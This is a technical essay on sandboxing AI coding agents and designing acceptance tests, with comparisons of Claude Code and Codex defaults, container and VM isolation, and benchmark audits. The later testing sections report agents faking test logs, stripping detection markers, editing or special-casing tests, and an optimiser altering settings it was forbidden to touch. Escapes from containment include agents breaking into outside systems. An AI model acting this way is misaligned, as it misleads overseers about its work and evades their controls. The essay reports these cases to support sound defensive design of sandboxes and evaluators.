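Most people keep a product's default settings. The table lists the local defaults in the two companies' documentation as of June 2026. By November, Claude Code's sandbox also covered PowerShell commands.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to switch it on | Yes |
| What may a command write? | The current folder and its subfolders | The current folder and temporary folders such as /tmp |
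| What may it read? | Almost the whole computer, including the usual folders for login keys and cloud credentials | Any file, in Vaughan's simplified policy |
| Is the network on? | No domain is open in advance, and each new one triggers a prompt | No |
| What stays read-only? | Claude Code's settings.json files and the folder for company-wide settings | The .git, .agents and .codex folders, with everything in them |

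The first row matters most because Claude Code now uses a classifier to approve actions automatically by default, but a developer still has to turn on the sandbox separately. Without the sandbox, a command that the classifier wrongly allows runs with the developer's full authority. Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on single actions, not an isolation boundary. Codex has the safer default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it also recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where edits are hard to undo.

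The two products also treat Git differently. The .git folder contains a project's history and hooks, which are scripts that run when a developer commits or merges. Codex protects the whole folder, so the agent can't commit from inside the sandbox. Claude Code's documentation says that in a linked worktree, a second working copy that shares the same history, the sandbox lets the agent commit but keeps the hooks and Git settings read-only. Codex's rule better protects the history that a rollback depends on, but it prompts the user more often.

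Codex's network setting can mislead people because turning it on gives commands unrestricted network access unless the user also enables a second feature that limits traffic to listed domains. OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a managed policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain. The policy also forbids the mode that turns off the sandbox.

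In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. The figure measures convenience. It doesn't show that sandboxing reduces prompts "safely", as Anthropic wrote, because it doesn't count harmful commands that the sandbox stopped or missed. Turning off all permission checks would reduce prompts even more. Fewer prompts may indirectly improve safety if people read the remaining ones more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure this.

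### Containers

A container gives a group of programs its own file system, process list and network connection, but the programs still use the host machine's kernel. The developer chooses which of the host's folders to mount, or make visible inside the container, and the rest are absent. The *Alternatives* document for workmux, a tool that runs coding agents in containers or virtual machines, stresses this point. It makes a container safer for secrets than operating-system rules, which leave the folder of login keys exposed if someone forgets to block it.

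The whole agent, including its file tools, hooks and tool servers, can also run inside a container. This takes more work to set up than switching on a built-in sandbox, because the container needs the right compilers, packages and network rules. Anthropic and OpenAI publish example container setups with a firewall that blocks unlisted destinations. OpenAI warns that its firewall is only a starting point and that a malicious project can still send out anything in the container, including the agent's login credentials.

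The main weakness of containers is the shared kernel. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* notes that programs have escaped from containers in practice by exploiting kernel flaws. A container's settings can also remove much of its protection. Many agents need to build and start containers themselves, and Docker explains that doing so from inside a container normally requires a privileged mode, which greatly weakens the isolation. The problem is real, though Docker has a reason to emphasise it because it offers a microVM product as an alternative.

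Putting one sandbox inside another can also cause trouble. Bubblewrap often can't start normally in a container, and Claude Code has a setting that lets Bubblewrap run there in a weaker form. Anthropic advises using this setting only if the container already provides the isolation the team needs. OpenAI similarly says that Codex users can turn off the inner sandbox if the container is the intended boundary, but should then open only trusted projects.

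### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor, supported by the processor, divides the physical computer among such machines. An attacker inside one has to break out of both the guest system and the virtual hardware to reach the host, and the virtual hardware exposes far less code to attack than a full kernel does. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for agents but doesn't include it among its three mandatory controls. Anthropic calls a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation among the options it lists and rates the setup effort as high.

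MicroVMs have made it easier to sandbox an agent in a virtual machine. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly and uses little memory. *cc deep dive 12 lock him up* (The-gigi, 2026) describes Docker's version as close to a container in start-up time and memory use. Each microVM includes its own copy of the Docker service, so an agent can build and start containers without special access to the host.

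Both companies also run agents on their own servers. Anthropic's cloud sessions use virtual machines, while OpenAI's cloud version of Codex uses containers. Codex runs a cloud task in two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets the user has configured, so that it can install packages. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access. This order is worth copying in a self-built sandbox, because most projects need the network mainly to install packages.

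A separate kernel protects the host, but not data that the user copies into the virtual machine or accounts that the agent can reach from there. If the billing agent has a production password, it can still delete the invoices from inside the virtual machine.

### What an intact sandbox leaves open

The default settings let the agent read secrets, though this is the easiest gap to close. On a developer's machine, secrets are usually in the folders for login keys, the .env files where projects store passwords, and environment variables, which Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit from the parent program. Both products let users block particular files and folders. Claude Code can also remove credentials for Anthropic and the cloud providers from the environment, and Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.187 to v2.1.191 Major Updates*, reports that in June Anthropic added a separate setting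 for protecting credentials. A team has to turn these protections on, and even then a sandbox doesn't stop whatever the agent reads from going to the company that runs the model.

An agent that can edit a project can also affect the system outside the sandbox after it has finished, because other programs may later run the files it changed. These files include build scripts, test settings and the code of outside packages stored in the project. If the billing agent changes a package that formats dates, the change has no effect outside the sandbox until the developer starts the application in an ordinary terminal, where it runs with the developer's permissions. Zed points out that some code editors automatically run parts of a project to analyse it, so changed code can run without the developer starting anything.

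Folder rules can't fully solve this, because the agent's job is to edit the project. OpenAI advises treating changes to scripts, build steps and shared folders as sensitive. Zed suggests reading the diff before committing and turning off editor features that run project code. A stronger measure is to build and test the project inside the sandbox too, and to let nothing out until a gate has accepted it. On Linux, Anthropic's runtime makes its list of protected files when it starts, so the list doesn't cover a new repository that the agent creates inside the project during the session. Anthropic recommends inspecting everything the session created.

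The third problem is that a service on the allowlist may be able to reach much further than the sandbox can. The billing agent needs GitHub to push its branch, but GitHub also hosts other people's repositories, so the agent could send the company's code to a stranger's account. Anthropic warns against allowing such broad domains. Its standard proxy checks only the name of the requested site and can't inspect the encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to get past the allowlist. The same problem exists on the local machine, where an agent with access to the host's Docker service effectively has access to the host. Containment has also failed at OpenAI, whose incident report describes how its agents left an evaluation environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

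Replacing a broad service with a narrow one helps limit what an agent can do. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the agent sends its Git requests to a proxy, using a credential that works only there. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the branch set for the session, then adds the user's real token and forwards the request to GitHub. The agent can still push bad code to that branch, but it can't use the proxy to push to another one.

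Finally, the sandbox can have bugs of its own. Zed's developers say they designed theirs to be "totally unbreakable", even against a determined attacker who controls the project's files. But they also warn that operating systems have had bugs in their security features before, and that their own code may contain some. They describe a case on Windows where they can't give the same guarantee, although they failed to exploit it in testing. Users should therefore assume that any one layer may fail.

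### Choosing a design for the task

In most cases, the choice of sandbox depends on whether someone is watching the agent and what the agent could reach if the sandbox failed. Anthropic recommends its built-in sandbox for everyday work on a developer's own machine. For unattended runs, it considers that sandbox insufficient and recommends a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, so that hooks and tool servers are isolated too. The first and third rows below follow this advice, and the others apply the same reasoning to other cases.

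A self-modifying agent needs the most isolation because it rewrites its own hooks and tools. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* experiments used containers without network access, which is a defensible minimum. Now that microVMs add little overhead, a separate kernel seems worthwhile when nobody is watching the agent. Such an agent still needs some network access to call its model. A single proxy that forwards only those calls and adds the key itself is enough, and it keeps the key out of the agent's reach, unlike the SICA container, where the agent could access the keys.

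| Task | Design | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a local project with a developer present | Operating-system rules | Block reading of credential folders and approve domains one at a time |
| Testing short functions from a cooperative model | Language restrictions with a time limit | A container as soon as outsiders can influence the code |
| Working unattended on a trusted project | A container, or operating-system rules around the whole agent | A firewall with an allowlist, and no production credentials |
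| Working on a stranger's project | A virtual machine that the team deletes afterwards | No credentials, and no opening of the edited project on the host before review |
| Building and starting containers | A microVM with its own Docker service | No access to the host's Docker service |
| Scoring many candidates for an optimiser | A new container or microVM for each candidate | No network beyond model calls, limits on memory, processes and time, and an evaluator outside the sandbox |
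| Running a self-modifying agent unattended | A virtual machine with its own kernel | One proxy for model calls, the accepted version and the evaluator stored outside, and only a proposed diff coming out |

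## Writing the tests that decide whether a code change is accepted

The billing agent can write a patch (a proposed set of edits) that charges every customer twice, even when the agent runs in a perfectly isolated virtual machine. Most of the evidence for accepting or refusing that patch has to come from tests.

### From syntax checks to held-out tests

Engineers usually run the fastest checks first and stop at the first failure. Checking the syntax of one file takes a fraction of a second, while testing the whole billing system with a fresh database and invented customers might take an hour. The order affects only how long testing takes, because a patch has to pass every check to be accepted.

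| Check | A fault it catches in the billing program | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parse and build | A missing bracket, or a package that no longer installs | A wrong tax rate |
| Type and static checks | Code that passes text where a function expects a date | A valid date that happens to be the wrong one |
| Unit tests | The invoice function still fails on 29 February | Damage to other parts of the program |
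| Regression tests | The fix breaks credit notes, which share the same date code | A change in behaviour that no old test describes |
| Property-based tests | A rare mix of prices whose rounded tax doesn't match the total | A breach of any rule that nobody wrote down |
| Security checks | A customer's name can end up inside a database command | A design that lets any customer open any invoice |
| Held-out tests | A patch that fits the visible tests and little else | Anything the hidden tests also leave out |

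Static checks analyze code without running it. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for any input, such as that an invoice's lines add up to its total, and a program checks the rule on hundreds of random invoices.

Random inputs are good at finding cases that nobody thought of. *ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that reorganises another agent's files and tools so that the agent costs less to run. In one experiment, the optimiser wrote a helper that split database commands at every semicolon, which broke any command with a semicolon inside quoted text. The fault went unnoticed from the first optimisation step to the fifth. Meanwhile, the other agent treated its own code as the source of the fault and used tokens rebuilding it. A property-based test that fed the helper random punctuation would probably have found the fault in seconds.

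A bug fix needs at least one test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. For example, a test for 29 February that passes before the fix doesn't test a leap-day bug. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 33 studies of how researchers judge patches and recommends reporting this kind of test separately from regression tests, since a patch can fix the reported bug and break something else.

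The gate also has to confirm that the tests ran. If the test program crashes or finds no test files, a poorly written script may treat the absence of failures as a pass. The script should reject the change in these cases, and Wu and colleagues advise recording which tests ran and how each one ended. They describe a project that fixed the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. That fix changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified without any new tests.

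Held-out tests come last, partly to save resources and partly because the agent learns something about them from every verdict it receives. The gate should therefore reject a patch that fails a syntax check without running the held-out tests.

### Coverage and mutation testing

Coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of its branches, that run during the tests. It is cheap to measure and easy to misread. Here is a five-line function that charges a 5% fee on invoices more than 30 days late:

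```python
def late_fee(amount, days_late):
    fee = 0
    if days_late > 30:
        fee = amount * 0.05
    return fee
```

Two tests seem to settle the matter:

```python
assert late_fee(200, 45) == 10
assert late_fee(200, 10) == 0
```

Together, the two tests run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. If someone changes `>` to `>=`, customers who are exactly 30 days late are charged a fee they don't owe, and both tests still pass. A third test, `assert late_fee(200, 30) == 0`, catches the fault. Coverage doesn't reveal the gap because the first two tests already run that line. It would stay at 100% if someone deleted the assertions and left only the two function calls.

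Mutation testing looks for this sort of gap by making deliberate faults, called mutants, and counting how many the tests catch. Suppose a tool makes four mutants of `late_fee`, each with one change: `>` to `>=`, `>` to `<`, 0.05 to 0.06, and the starting fee from 0 to 0.0. The two original tests catch the reversed comparison and the wrong rate but miss `>=`. The last mutant isn't a fault, since 0 and 0.0 are the same amount of money, so it is left out and the tests score two out of three. Mutation testing takes more work than measuring coverage, partly because somebody has to identify such harmless mutants and the suite has to run again for every mutant.

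In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of what each method adds. They used GPT-5 to write extra tests for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, then reran patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. With these initial extra tests, at least one of those patches failed in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run raised the number to 198. Finally, a model wrote mutants, which were plausible but incorrect fixes that passed the existing tests, and adding tests to catch them raised the number to 251.

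Coverage added 8 tasks and mutation added 53. The comparison isn't quite fair to coverage, because a model that writes many tests will already run most of the relevant lines. Still, a team with good coverage and some money left should probably spend it on mutants. The process cost about $5 for each task whose tests it strengthened. It needs a correct fix to start from, so it can't be used on open bugs, but a company could apply it to bugs it has already fixed.

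### When correct patches fail

A test suite can reject correct work or accept faulty work. Fixing one of these problems tends to make the other worse, so a single "error rate" for a suite isn't much use.

OpenAI's two audits in 2026 are mostly about rejected work. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other problems.

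One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. Another task description covered only one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three. Models often repaired the described fault and failed on the other two.

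The 59.4% rate applies only to OpenAI's sample, which it chose from tasks that a strong model kept failing. The 82 flawed tasks in that sample make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Even if every other task were sound, that share would exceed the 5% to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Either the reviewers applied different standards or Epoch's estimate was too low.

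OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An independent audit in the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

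These benchmarks take their tests from real projects, where a programmer wrote them to go with one particular fix. A company's own tests usually have the same origin. If the billing agent's patch fails, it is therefore worth checking whether the ticket included everything the test requires. If it didn't, sending the agent back to try again teaches it to guess what the test checks.

Agents can write such tests too. While working on a search library, the optimiser that Li and colleagues built added a check that failed any fix containing a certain piece of code. The check saved time on one batch of training tasks, but on the next batch it rejected some correct fixes, and the target agent had to spend much longer getting around it.

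### When faulty patches pass

OpenAI's first audit provided little evidence about the opposite error because it started from tasks that a model often failed, and a test that accepts everything rarely causes a failure. The second audit looked for tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. The investigating agents found them in 4.1% of tasks and the human reviewers in 9.4%, the largest disagreement between the two groups.

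Faulty code can pass a weak test. One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the official fix converts it to text. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed this test without converting the password and would fail on one stored as a number.

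Across the benchmark, Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks initially required the official solution, and the researchers had to find and correct these by hand. They then classified 100 of the rejected patches by type of error and counted 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes and 18 others. They had no category for correct patches that the new tests wrongly rejected. I'm a little wary of treating all 2,184 as faulty.

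UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the benchmark, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so the measured rate of faulty passes depends heavily on how thoroughly the patches are checked.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) checked 877 passing patches from three systems in two other ways. SWE-bench normally skips test files that the official fix didn't change. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches failed. They also generated inputs to compare each patch's behavior with that of the official fix, and found differences for 260 patches. A difference doesn't always mean the patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues report that a manual check of 77 of these patches found 22 wrong and 4 correct, while the requirements didn't establish whether the other 51 were correct.

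Maintainers may also reject a patch that works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch that someone submits for review.) This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, when they didn't know which patches were human-written. After the same adjustment, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests.

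Some of the refused patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but many had faults of style or ignored the project's conventions, which no test in the table above would catch. The agents got one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so current agents may well do better. METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches, and found that they had on 1 of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit.

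### What a pass is worth

The two kinds of error combine in a way that is easier to see with numbers. The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any real suite. Suppose 70% of an agent's patches are correct, and the test suite passes 98% of the correct ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 patches, 700 are correct and 686 of those pass. Another 300 are faulty and 60 of those pass. The chance that a passing patch is correct is

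P(correct | pass) = (0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 686 / 746 ≈ 92%

That figure is respectable for a suite that misses one fault in five, largely because 70% of the agent's patches were correct before anyone ran a test. If only 40% were correct, a patch that passed the same suite would have a 77% chance of being correct. A team that moves its agent from routine fixes to harder work should therefore expect a smaller share of passing patches to be correct, even with the same tests.

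Repeated attempts are worse. An agent that submits ten independent faulty patches gets at least one of them through with probability

1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Even if a test suite passes only 5% of faulty patches, an agent that submits ten of them has about a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the results are independent. If the gate records only the successful submission, reviewers can't see how many attempts came before it. The gate should therefore log every attempt and send the task to a person after a few failures.

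Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that makes the same mistake ten times gains nothing from the extra tries, but one that reads each failure message and changes the code just enough to clear it may pass more often than the formula predicts. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, agents revised their patches for 449 tasks against generated tests, and the researchers then ran tests the agents hadn't seen. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first attempts passed the visible tests, and 50 of those failed the hidden ones. After revision, 251 passed the visible tests, and 64 of those failed the hidden ones. Revision therefore increased the number of passing patches by 22 and the number of faulty ones among them by 14. With GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. Both models are old, but most coding agents still revise a patch until the tests pass.

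Wu and colleagues cite experiments with an older kind of repair program in which larger test suites prevented some faulty repairs but also reduced the number of correct ones, because running the tests used up time the program needed to search for a fix.

### How agents interfere with their own tests

An agent can get a passing result without making a correct change. If it can edit the repository, it can usually edit the tests too, so it can weaken an assertion, for example by making the test for 29 February accept any due date. It can also special-case the test by recognising that one invoice and returning the expected answer without fixing the calculation. Or it can report that the tests passed when it never ran them.

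The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example in a self-modifying agent. Its loop resembles SICA's, but according to *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, a separate model proposes each improvement and weaker versions occasionally become parents of the next ones. The best version's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. As with SICA, this score comes from the same benchmark that guided the search.

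Zhang and colleagues also reported that the agent sometimes wrote text that looked like the log of a successful test run, although it had not run the tests. The false log became part of the material it worked from, and it continued as if its changes had passed. The researchers tried to have the system fix this problem, and scored versions with a check for invented tool use. One version got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

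This score-seeking is weak evidence of intent, but its effect on the person running the acceptance tests is the same whether or not it is intentional.

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat to pass tests. It uses tasks from existing benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written description. An honest solution has to fail these tests, so every pass is a sign of cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which a single expected value had been altered. Agents edited the tests, special-cased them and found less obvious ways around them.

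The setup is artificial. An agent that finds a test at odds with the description might reasonably conclude that the test is right and the description is out of date. But the instructions told agents to follow the description, and a maintainer would want to know about the contradiction. OpenAI's models cheated much less when they were given a way to stop and report the problem. A similar option is easy to add for the billing agent, which should be able to close a ticket with "the test contradicts the request" and have a person read it.

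Cheating can also greatly distort a measurement. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours when it counted detected cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted those attempts as successes. METR didn't regard either number as robust. An evaluator who misses the cheating, or has no rule for handling it, could therefore be wrong about an agent by a factor of more than twenty.

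### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

The permission scope already requires approval for changes to existing tests, and the simplest way to enforce this is to make those tests read-only while the agent works. The test settings and the program that runs the tests should also be read-only, since an agent can pass by changing which tests run. ImpossibleBench found that read-only tests stopped direct edits but did not prevent special-casing, because an agent that can read a test can still write code to fit it.

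Because agents can invent test results, a separate evaluator needs to check their changes. It runs outside the agent's sandbox and ignores the agent's reports. It takes only the proposed diff, applies it to a clean copy of the project, and runs its own copy of the tests. The false logs described in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* would not have affected the outcome of such a check.

Even a separate evaluator has to run the patched code, which may share a process with the test that checks it. Wu and colleagues mention an early repair benchmark built on the programming language PHP, in which the patched interpreter was also used to evaluate its own tests. It is safer to run the billing program in one process, collect the invoices it produces, and compare them with the expected ones in another process that the patch can't affect.

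Special-casing is harder to prevent, and held-out tests are the main defence. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing. An agent can't write a special case for an invoice it has never seen, so code that fits only the visible examples will probably fail the hidden tests. A company could hold back a fifth of its tests and add a hidden test for each new production fault.

Hidden tests become less useful as an agent gets feedback from them. If the agent learns that its patch failed and revises it, the tests have guided the revision, even though the agent never read them. Wu and colleagues say that such tests no longer count as unseen. The agent should therefore get few attempts at them and little detail about failures. Once an agent has worked against a set of hidden tests for a while, the team can move them into the visible suite and write new ones. Benchmarks that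 people use to choose between agents become less useful in the same way.

Models may also pass hidden tests by recalling or copying existing solutions. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's official fixes or task details from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter name it remembered from the project's release notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A company's private tests avoid the memorization problem. To prevent copying, the sandbox's copy of the repository must not include later commits or the branch that holds the hidden tests.

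Task sets from untrusted sources can corrupt a self-modifying agent, so whoever runs the evaluator should know where every task came from.

### Reviewing the tests that agents write

Agents write a large share of new tests, and those tests can be wrong in the same way as the code. For example, a contract may say that an invoice from 29 February falls due on 28 February the next year. If the billing agent uses 1 March in both the function and the test, the test will pass. A reviewer based on the same model may also miss the error.

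Using a program's current behavior as the expected answer is a quick way to produce regression tests, and it works well for code that nobody means to change. But Wu and colleagues point out that assertions copied from a faulty program can preserve the fault that the patch is supposed to remove.

SWEPatchTest is a benchmark of 619 tasks that measures how well generated tests tell good patches from bad ones. The best configuration wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the official fix in 59% of tasks. The tests did that and also classified every sampled patch correctly in only 9%. The second standard is strict because one misjudged patch is enough to fail it, and the labels come from the benchmarks' own imperfect tests. Still, the gap suggests that failing before the fix and passing after it is weak evidence that a new test can tell good patches from bad ones.

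Outside review of agent-written tests can therefore concentrate on where the expected value came from and whether the ticket or the contract supports it, whether the test fails on the old code, and whether it would catch two or three deliberate faults near the change. A program can check the test against the old code and the deliberate faults, but someone who knows what the billing system is supposed to do has to check the expected values. That person can read five expected values much faster than five hundred lines of code.

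Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers assigned to each patch. All five agreed on only 118. For a change to something like tax calculation, it makes sense to have a second reviewer and to record disagreements without forcing a verdict.

### Written rules and enforced rules

Teams often try to prevent tampering by telling the agent not to do it. In ImpossibleBench, stricter instructions reduced cheating, in some settings by a lot. But the *Darwin Gödel Machine* removed the markers despite an instruction not to. *ENVOPT*, by comparison, combined a written rule with an enforced one.

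Li and colleagues let their optimiser change the files, tools and guidance around a target agent. They told it in writing that the target's model and harness were "not yours to touch". They also enforced the rule: at the end of each step, their program kept only the folder the optimiser was allowed to edit and discarded everything else. In the sixth step on one benchmark, the optimiser tried to change the target's reasoning effort anyway, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. The change had no effect on the final test, because it wasn't in the folder that survived. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Li and colleagues write that they observed no changes to the harness, so their account is inconsistent.)

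The instructions on that benchmark also put the optimiser under pressure, stating that the project would lose its funding and the team would be gone unless costs fell by at least 20%. Lowering the reasoning effort is an obvious way to save money. One incident can't show that the pressure caused the attempt, but a written rule seems unreliable when the optimiser also faces a threat like this.

The optimiser also had no programs for checking the answers to its training tasks, so it couldn't raise a score by writing the answers into the files. After each step, the pipeline ran a separate set of validation tasks with real checks, and it stopped if costs rose or accuracy fell noticeably. The optimiser still found real improvements without access to the checks. On AutomationBench, a set of simulated office tasks, the target agent's cost fell by 73% and its pass rate rose from 2.3% to 16.7% on tasks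 that neither the optimiser nor the validation step had used.

Without real checks, the optimiser sometimes scored answers by their length or by matching keywords, which often hurt performance on unseen tasks. Li and colleagues noticed this on the validation set and rewrote the instructions to forbid it. The fix was sensible, but it meant that the validation set had begun to shape the system and only the final test tasks had not influenced it.

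Their enforcement also left a gap because it acted only at the end of a step. While the reasoning effort was altered, the optimiser measured its other changes on an agent that would never run in practice, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced its later choices. A stricter design would let the optimiser request a run of the target agent but keep the target's settings in a service that the optimiser can't write to.

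## Checking changes to configuration and execution graphs

Suppose the team moves the 30 days in the `late_fee` function into a settings file so that staff can change the grace period without editing code. The function's unit test usually sets the period to 30 itself, calls the function for invoices 45 and 10 days late, and compares the results. If an agent later changes the deployed file from 30 to 3, customers who pay four days late are charged a fee, but the test still passes because it never reads that file.

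Similarly, a rewired graph can pass unit tests. For example, a graph might have one node that drafts a refund, one that checks it and one that pays it. If an agent removes the link that sends drafts to the checker, each node still passes its own tests.

In *Configuration Testing*, Xu and Legunsen (2019) argue that teams should test the value they are about to deploy together with the code that uses it. In their example, Hadoop's distributed file system needs a key file when a backup server takes over from a failed one. The project's unit test supplies its own key file, while Xu and Legunsen's version loads the deployed setting and tries to open a connection with it. They tried the approach on 45 misconfigurations that stay hidden until the program needs the setting, and unit-level tests caught them all. For 43, the project's existing tests were enough once the deployed value replaced the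 hard-coded one. Xu and Legunsen drew the cases from their own earlier dataset and call the results preliminary. In a follow-up, *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report that such tests also detect real configuration changes that cause failures.

According to the abstract of a 2023 Google talk, *Configuration testing for Borg at Google*, ordinary unit tests are impractical for configuration in most cases because configuration is closer to data than to code. This is compatible with Xu and Legunsen's approach. A settings file does nothing by itself, so they run the program that reads it.

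### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, a generated configuration file broke the network for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage, which no AI agent caused, to a change the company made to database permissions at 11:05 UTC.

1. Every five minutes, a query collected the list of "features", which are the traits a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a bot. The resulting file went out to the whole network.
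2. The permission change made a second set of tables visible. The query didn't say which database it meant, so it now returned duplicate rows.
3. The proxy that relays visitors' traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare normally used about 60. The new file went over the limit, and the proxy crashed instead of handling the error.

(Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120. It must have grown by more than that, or held features that the model didn't use.)

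Visitors saw error pages. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. This led the team to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an earlier file.

Customers on an older version of the proxy got no errors, but the proxy gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules that block bots would have turned away many real visitors. A bad setting made by an agent could easily fail in the same way, with every component running and no error in any log.

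Counting the features before publishing the file would have caught the fault. Cloudflare has since decided to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as those from users. According to Cloudflare (2026), its systems now reject a file they can't read and keep using the last good one. Cloudflare also releases configuration in stages, as it already did with code. On 5 December, it had released a second configuration change to its whole network at once, which disrupted 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

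An optimiser's settings are generated files too. A gate shouldn't trust them more because they come from inside the company.

### What an execution graph consists of

Yue and colleagues define a reusable execution graph as

Ḡ = (V, E, Φ, Σ, A)

- V is the set of nodes.
- E is the set of directed edges, which carry control, data or messages between nodes.
- Φ holds the node parameters, such as prompts, tool descriptions, model choices and verifier settings.
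- Σ is the scheduling policy, which determines the next node, what may run in parallel and when to stop.
- A is the set of admissible edits, meaning the parts of the graph that a run may switch on or change.

An agent can change the system's behaviour through any of the five parts. If it rewrites the refund checker's prompt from "compare the amount with the invoice" to "confirm that the amount is a number", only Φ changes, and a diagram of the graph looks the same. Widening A has no effect until a later run does something the old A did not allow. A gate therefore has to compare all five parts with the accepted version.

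Yue and colleagues also separate three things that people tend to call "the workflow". The template is the reusable design Ḡ. The realised graph is the structure that one run uses. The trace records the state, action, observation and cost at each step of that run. If the billing template has a branch for foreign currencies, the realised graph for a ticket in euros includes that branch, and the trace might show that the exchange-rate lookup failed once and then worked.

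Evidence about a template, a realised graph or a trace doesn't automatically apply to the other two. A thousand clean traces cover only the paths those runs took. A checked template covers a run only if the run's realised graph stayed within the template, so the harness should record the realised graph for every run and compare it with the template.

### How much the graph may change at run time

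A fixed graph can still include branches, such as "if the lookup fails, retry once", which are part of the template and which a team can check before release. Yue and colleagues distinguish three ways a run can go beyond these branches and determine part of its own structure.

With selection, a run switches on parts of a larger fixed graph, for example by leaving out two of five reviewing agents on an easy ticket. Yue and colleagues say such a run inherits its validity from the larger graph. This is easy to prove for rules about paths. Deleting nodes and edges never creates a new path, so if every path to the refund went through the checker before, every remaining path still does. But the proof fails if the harness skips over a node instead of deleting it, because skipping joins the node's neighbours with a new edge. Deletion can also leave a node with no next step. The team should check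 the larger graph once, forbid skipping the checker, and test each selection for dead ends.

With generation, a model writes a new graph for each task before the task starts. No earlier check covers that graph, so the harness has to check it against every graph rule before the first node runs. These checks are fast enough to run for each task. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) ran a set of structural checks on a synthetic graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second.

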